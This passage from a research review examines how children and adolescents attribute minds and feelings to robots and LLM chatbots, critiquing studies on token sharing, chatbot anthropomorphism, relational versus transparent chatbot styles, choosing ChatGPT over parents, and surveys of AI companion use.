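Basu suggests that people begin life sceptical of unfamiliar sources and become less so as they grow up. Neither study, as she describes it, included adults for comparison, and other research suggests the opposite. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch in which younger children were more willing than older ones to trust a voice assistant to answer questions about personal information as well as facts. A four-year-old may test Alexa more openly than a ten-year-old because he doesn't yet know what it can do, and still believe more of what it tells him.

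### Four tokens for a rock

The question of whether children are pretending came up again in a 2025 *Cognition* paper by Reinecke and colleagues, which covers 415 children and 156 adults. In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard one story in which a boy called Matt pushes Drew to the ground and another in which he calls Drew a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children then said how much this hurt Drew and what Drew was capable of. Adults answered the same questions online. The table gives average ratings from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

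| What Drew can do or feel | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, remember, control himself (children) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Plan, remember, control himself (adults) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| Feel fear, hunger, anger, happiness (children) | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Feel fear, hunger, anger, happiness (adults) | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Was hurt by Matt (children) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Was hurt by Matt (adults) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

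Adults and children roughly agreed that a robot can plan and remember, but disagreed about whether it can feel. In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children were less likely than younger ones to think the robot could feel hunger and fear, and more likely to think that pushing it was okay. Children who thought it had fewer feelings also tended to think mistreating it was less wrong.

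These children also rated the toy bear surprisingly high, which made Reinecke and colleagues wonder whether they were pretending. To test this with something at stake, they gave another 151 children four tokens each, which the children could exchange for a prize or share with Drew. This time Drew could also be a rock. A child who is only pretending that a robot has feelings should keep her tokens.

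On average, children gave the rock significantly less than they gave the boy or the robot. No other differences were significant, including the one between the boy and the robot. Adults are usually less generous when they believe their partner is a machine. The older the children were, the less they gave the robot, the bear and the rock compared with the boy, and children who credited Drew with more of a mind gave more.

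Some children also gave tokens to the rock. Reinecke and colleagues argue that a child who was only pretending that a rock matters shouldn't have given up tokens for it, so they think it possible that younger children sincerely believed in the robot's mind. But an adult had just seriously asked how many tokens the rock should get, and a polite child might conclude that giving it some was the right thing to do. The experimenter also watched every choice, which Reinecke and colleagues accept may have made the children more generous.

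Letting children choose in private would remove some of that pressure. Researchers could also ask each child afterwards what Drew the rock was going to buy. A child who laughed would probably have been playing, but a serious answer would be harder to explain.

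## Children and teenagers with AI chatbots

Robovie could hold a conversation only because two technicians were controlling it from another room. An LLM chatbot needs no operator, and the child chooses the topic. When American children tested voice assistants with questions about unicorns, the assistants often answered that they didn't know, whereas ChatGPT can discuss unicorns for as long as a child likes.

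A chatbot can also produce fluent sentences about the child's feelings or its own, and fit each reply to the child. If a seven-year-old boy writes that his hamster has died, the chatbot can use the hamster's name, choose words he understands and ask what the hamster was like.

This fluency worsens a problem with the Robovie study, in which the robot told the children that it was scared. What a chatbot writes about its own feelings depends largely on how its developer trained and instructed it. Suppose Nora, who covers the vacuum cleaner with a tea towel, asks a chatbot whether it gets cold. One chatbot might reply that it is a program without a body, while another, which plays a friendly bear, might reply that it loves a blanket. If a researcher later asks Nora whether chatbots get cold, her answer will partly depend on which one she used.

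### What prompts children to humanise a chatbot

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, of people under 18 using LLM chatbots. They collected the features that seemed to lead children to treat the chatbots as humanlike and compared these features with Epley's three-factor theory.

Nineteen studies pointed to a humanlike persona, such as a voice, the use of "I" or a character with a life story. One such character was Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision. Sixteen studies pointed to companionship, as when a chatbot introduced itself as "your AI friend" and responded with sympathy. Fourteen pointed to help that adapted to the child, such as an easier question for one who hesitated. Ten pointed to nonhuman characters, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon.

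These counts measure how often researchers noticed a feature, not how much difference it made. Only three of the 35 studies were purely quantitative, most lasted one or a few sessions, and 28 used OpenAI's models. Features that designers like to build in will also appear often in the counts, whether or not children care about them.

Jayathilake and Ma argue that if children humanise the emu and the lagoon, conversation alone must be enough, so giving a chatbot a robot's face may do little to stop children humanising it. People's responses to the text-only computers of the 1990s support this, as does Lombard and Xu's view that responsiveness may be sufficient by itself. But some of these characters also had voices or cartoon faces, and children know from picture books that animals and trees in stories can talk, so a talking emu may be a familiar sort of character to a six-year-old. To test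 the claim, researchers would need to give other children the same conversation in a plain text box.

Jayathilake and Ma link adaptive help to effectance motivation, because good help makes the chatbot less puzzling and the child more competent. This link also fits Epley's theory only loosely. In the theory, people attribute a mind to a thing when they need to explain or predict it, so a chatbot that never puzzles a child should give her less reason to see a mind in it.

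Another of their findings fits the theory better. In 12 studies, children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms. When it fell silent, some thought it was hungry, tired, scared or dead, and when it misunderstood, some thought it was stupid or wasn't listening. A few then tried simpler words, as they might with a younger brother.

### "It's programmed" and "it's my friend"

In eight of the studies, children seemed to hold two views of the chatbot at once, which Jayathilake and Ma call *dual consciousness*. A child might explain that the chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask for its favourite colour or whether it feels happy. Jayathilake and Ma regard this as willing suspension of disbelief, not confusion, a view close to Clark and Fischer's account of how people treat robots.

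The two views needn't conflict, because a child can know that a chatbot is a program and still treat it socially, for example by asking its favourite colour. Many adults do the same. The man who called himself "married" to his Replika also described their world as make-believe. Calling a chatbot a friend is weak evidence of what a child thinks it is, since preschoolers agreed 82% of the time that a stuffed dog could be a friend.

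Other children in these studies believed that people had made the chatbot but that it could still think for itself. This is a reasonable conclusion for a nine-year-old to draw about a program whose answers nobody wrote in advance. The review puts both groups under one heading, so it is unclear how many children were playing and how many believed what they said.

Jayathilake and Ma worry most about the youngest children. In their sample, only children of about seven and over recognised a chatbot's standard disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model", which they think leaves younger children without a form of protection. They also report that romantic attachment to chatbots and deliberate abuse of them appear only in adolescence. But the disclaimer finding comes from two studies, and the findings on romance and abuse come from a single study. Few of the 35 studies included children under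 six, so a behaviour may be missing from the findings for that age because nobody looked for it.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a project that filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. The researchers worry that children may tell such a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either if the toy misreads them. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

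### A chatbot that cares and one that explains

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested whether a chatbot's style changes how young adolescents see it. They used an online research platform to recruit 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Both parents and children read two short chats, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

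GPT-4.5 generated both chats. In the *relational* one, the chatbot replies, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the *transparent* one, it replies, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." Both chatbots encourage the student to speak to the group. The adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Adolescents' rating | Relational style | Transparent style | Difference (*d*) |
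|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.7 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.7 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.6 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.4 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style changed how adolescents felt about the chatbot but not how useful they found it, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. This conclusion is hard to accept because the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, which they count as real, and in a sample of this size it would be highly significant in a plain comparison of the two averages. Their test adjusted for characteristics such as age, which probably explains the nonsignificant result. In the raw figures, the adolescents rated the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful, so its plainness may have a drawback.

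The "humanlike" rating mostly measures manner. It averages scores on five pairs of opposites, such as "fake" versus "realistic" and "communicates poorly" versus "communicates clearly". Only one pair, "not aware" versus "aware", is about having a mind. The researchers had asked for one chat that sounded like a friend and one that didn't, and the adolescents noticed the difference.

The adolescents also only read the chats, so they were rating how close they felt to a chatbot that had comforted somebody else. If they had talked to it about their own troubles, they might have felt closer to it or more irritated by it. The two invented students also differ. The first has had an "awful" day and thanks the chatbot, while the second has had a day that "wasn't good" and worries about seeming annoying. Some readers may simply have preferred the conversation that seemed to go better.

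Kim and colleagues then asked the adolescents which chatbot they would rather use, and the parents which one they would choose for their child. Excluding the 27 adolescents and 16 parents who wanted neither, 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents chose the relational chatbot, which promises to be there anytime. Parents were more cautious than their children, with 29% choosing the transparent chatbot, compared with 14% of adolescents. The rest liked both equally.

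### Who prefers the caring chatbot

The adolescents who chose the relational chatbot had, on average, poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who chose the transparent one. The questionnaires are scored so that a large reference group of young people averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Parents rated family relationships, with averages of 46.6 for the relational group and 51.9 for the transparent group. The adolescents rated their own anxiety, with averages of 51.3 and 44.9 respectively. Those who chose the relational chatbot also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots. Symptoms of depression did not differ significantly.

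The paper's full title describes relational chatbots as appealing especially to adolescents "who are socially and emotionally vulnerable", but the figures are less dramatic. An anxiety score of 51.3 is about normal. The unusual group is the adolescents who chose the transparent chatbot, about 35 of them, who were calmer than most. Two-thirds of the sample preferred the relational style, and a group that large can't consist mainly of troubled children.

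The link is also a correlation, measured on one occasion. Adolescents who get on badly with their families may want a warmer chatbot, which would fit the finding that adults who wanted company saw more of a mind in Replika. But long evenings talking to a warm chatbot might also have strained family relationships, or a third factor, such as the parents' attitude to technology, might have influenced both. The link with family relationships and anxiety remained when Kim and colleagues adjusted for how much the adolescents already used AI, which is weak evidence against the idea that chatbot use caused the strain.

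### Whether reminders change anything

Kim and colleagues present their results as support for reminding young people that a chatbot has no feelings, but the transparent chatbot differed from the relational one in much more than its reminder. It never referred to itself as "I", offered no sympathy of its own and made no promises. Any of these differences could have lowered the ratings without the reminder. The reminder was also only partial, because the same sentence said that the AI had no feelings but knew how students feel. In terms of the two dimensions of mind, this denies the AI experience but still attributes some agency to it.

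Earlier research by Caroline van Straten and her colleagues provides better evidence on the reminder itself. They studied a social robot that told children it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. According to Kim and colleagues, this research suggests that such honesty makes even young children see the robot as less like a person, trust it less and feel less close to it. People who want children to understand the machine accurately may consider that a success, but it also means that a reminder takes away some of what children enjoy.

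Reminders that a chatbot is an AI may not correct any mistaken belief in older children, because they may already know this. The older children in Jayathilake and Ma's review who could predict a chatbot's disclaimers had evidently seen them many times, and some probably paid them little attention. A reminder could still break the mood for a 14-year-old who knows what ChatGPT is, and so reduce closeness without changing belief. A five-year-old may really be mistaken about what a chatbot is, but a reminder can correct the mistake only if the child understands it.

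A child's closeness rating can fall without her having changed her mind about the chatbot, or stay high without her being deceived. Telling adults that their partner was an AI made them feel somewhat less close to it, but they still grew closer as they talked.

A sharper experiment would use four chatbots, two warm and two plain, with one of each pair reminding users that it has no feelings. Each adolescent would talk to one chatbot about their own life for several weeks. The researchers would then ask how close they felt to it and, separately, whether they thought it would miss them if they stopped writing. The reminders would have done what parents hope for if adolescents felt just as close to the warm chatbot that gave them, but fewer thought it would miss them.

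In recent interviews cited by Kim and colleagues, parents and experts recommended a notice at the start saying that the AI isn't a person and doesn't have feelings. A single notice is easy to add and probably harmless, but neither the robot research nor the transcripts tested whether children still remember it after many evenings of use.

### Asking a parent or asking ChatGPT

Children also turn to chatbots for answers, including to questions about people. In September 2026 Kim Astor and three colleagues published an experiment on this in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in Uppsala, Sweden. Each child had an iPad running ChatGPT's voice mode and a smartphone connected to a parent in a nearby room.

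After chatting freely with ChatGPT for about five minutes, each child heard 21 questions and chose whether to ask the parent or ChatGPT each one. Only the chosen source answered. Seven questions were factual, such as the distance to the moon, seven were personal, such as the child's first word, and seven required the child to interpret other people, such as why someone keeps looking at you in silence. The table converts the published scores into the average number of questions, out of seven, that children asked ChatGPT.

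| Kind of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| About other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Personal | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Children of both ages preferred ChatGPT for facts and, to about the same degree, for questions about other people. They preferred their parents for questions about themselves. One child said that the AI "knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me".

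The children could have chosen ChatGPT without thinking that it understood people or had something like a mind. Choosing an informant is mainly a judgement about who or what is likely to know the answer, and people often make that judgement about things without minds. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, gave 164 children aged 7 to 10 the same kind of choice between a person and Google's search engine. A child who picks Google for a history question isn't treating it as a person. Similarly, someone could look up the meaning of a stare in a book on body language without thinking that the book understands people.

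A child may also choose a source because it is more fun. In Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, 30 children aged 5 and 6 preferred learning about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo to learning about them from a person, but did not trust the device more. The children in the Astor study had just chatted with a lively voice that knew their names and interests, whereas they could ask their mothers about the moon any evening. The researchers list novelty, and the extra time children spent getting used to the AI, among that study's limits.

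Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that children, and adults too, were more inclined to ask a voice assistant about nature than about social matters. The Uppsala children made no such distinction. They may have noticed, during their five minutes with ChatGPT, that it talks about people far better than the older assistants did. If so, they were keeping track of what the machine can do, which doesn't require a view on whether it has a mind. The children in the two studies also differed in age and country, so the comparison is loose.

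The children's remarks are slightly better evidence of how they saw ChatGPT. Asked whether the AI could make mistakes, one six-year-old answered, "Yes, he just lied." Lying requires an intent to deceive, so this child was attributing an intention to ChatGPT. But this is one remark from 70 children, and the word "he" is weak evidence, because the students who watched Heider and Simmel's film also used it for a cardboard triangle.

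About 70% of the six-year-olds and 94% of the eight-year-olds said that the AI could make mistakes, yet only one eight-year-old thought that a parent knew more than the AI. Astor and colleagues call this a "developmental paradox", because the older children trusted the AI more relative to their parents while being more aware of its errors. But the older children's views are reasonable and consistent, since an encyclopaedia also contains more information than most parents know and still has mistakes.

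The researchers didn't ask the children why they made their choices. The researchers could learn more by adding a talking encyclopaedia that gives the same answers in a flat voice, and by asking the children whether ChatGPT knows what it is like to be stared at. If children chose the encyclopaedia for questions about people as readily as they chose ChatGPT, their choice of ChatGPT would not be evidence that they think it has a mind.

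### Counting young people's AI companions

Surveys show that many young people use chatbots for company, but the figures range from about one in eleven to three in four. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

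Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that 81% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Over half of the children who used one did so for homework or hobbies. Only 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* summarises the results.

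*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Kim and colleagues also asked their participants about companion apps, and cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
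|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 | Using a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Gallup, 16 countries | People aged 15 to 22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life, 11 countries | Adolescents and young adults | Having an AI companion | More than a third |
| Kim and colleagues, United States | Adolescents aged 11 to 15 | Any use of an app such as Character.AI or Replika | 58% |
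| Common Sense Media, United States | Adolescents aged 13 to 17 | Any use of an AI companion, broadly defined | About three-quarters |

Much of the difference between the surveys' figures comes from what each one counted. Under the broad definition, a girl who tells ChatGPT about her day has used an AI companion. Trying an app once is also very different from having a companion. The figures also depend on who took part. In Kim's sample, 52% of the parents had also used a companion app, which suggests that people who answer online surveys for money are unusually keen on AI. How many young people have an AI companion therefore depends on the meaning of "have", but a third is a fair figure for those who would say they have one.

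None of these figures measures what young people believe about the chatbot. A boy who ticks "companion" may think it cares about him, or may mean it passes the time on the bus. According to Crossmap News, most of the people with AI companions in Young Life's survey could open up to the program more easily than to certain friends or family members. Many teenagers would also find it easier to confide in a diary than in some of their relatives, so this finding may be less alarming than it sounds.

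Gallup also asked people with AI companions to rate the quality of the relationship. Nearly half of those in Australia rated it as high, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was in the middle. Gallup warns against comparing these scores with the ones for human friends, because people may expect different things from AI companions and friends.

The young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than the others. Gallup's researchers can't determine whether loneliness led them to the AI companion, the companion affected their social lives, or something else explains both. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions can't be replacing friends altogether for most of the young people who use them. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether these young people see their friends less than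 they used to.

Following the same children from before they first use a chatbot would help to answer that question, but research on relationships is scarce. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* reports that only 5.26% of the published research it reviewed looked at how AI affects children's relationships and attachment. Studies that begin before children use chatbots will also be hard to do in Britain, where four in five children aged 11 to 17 already use them.
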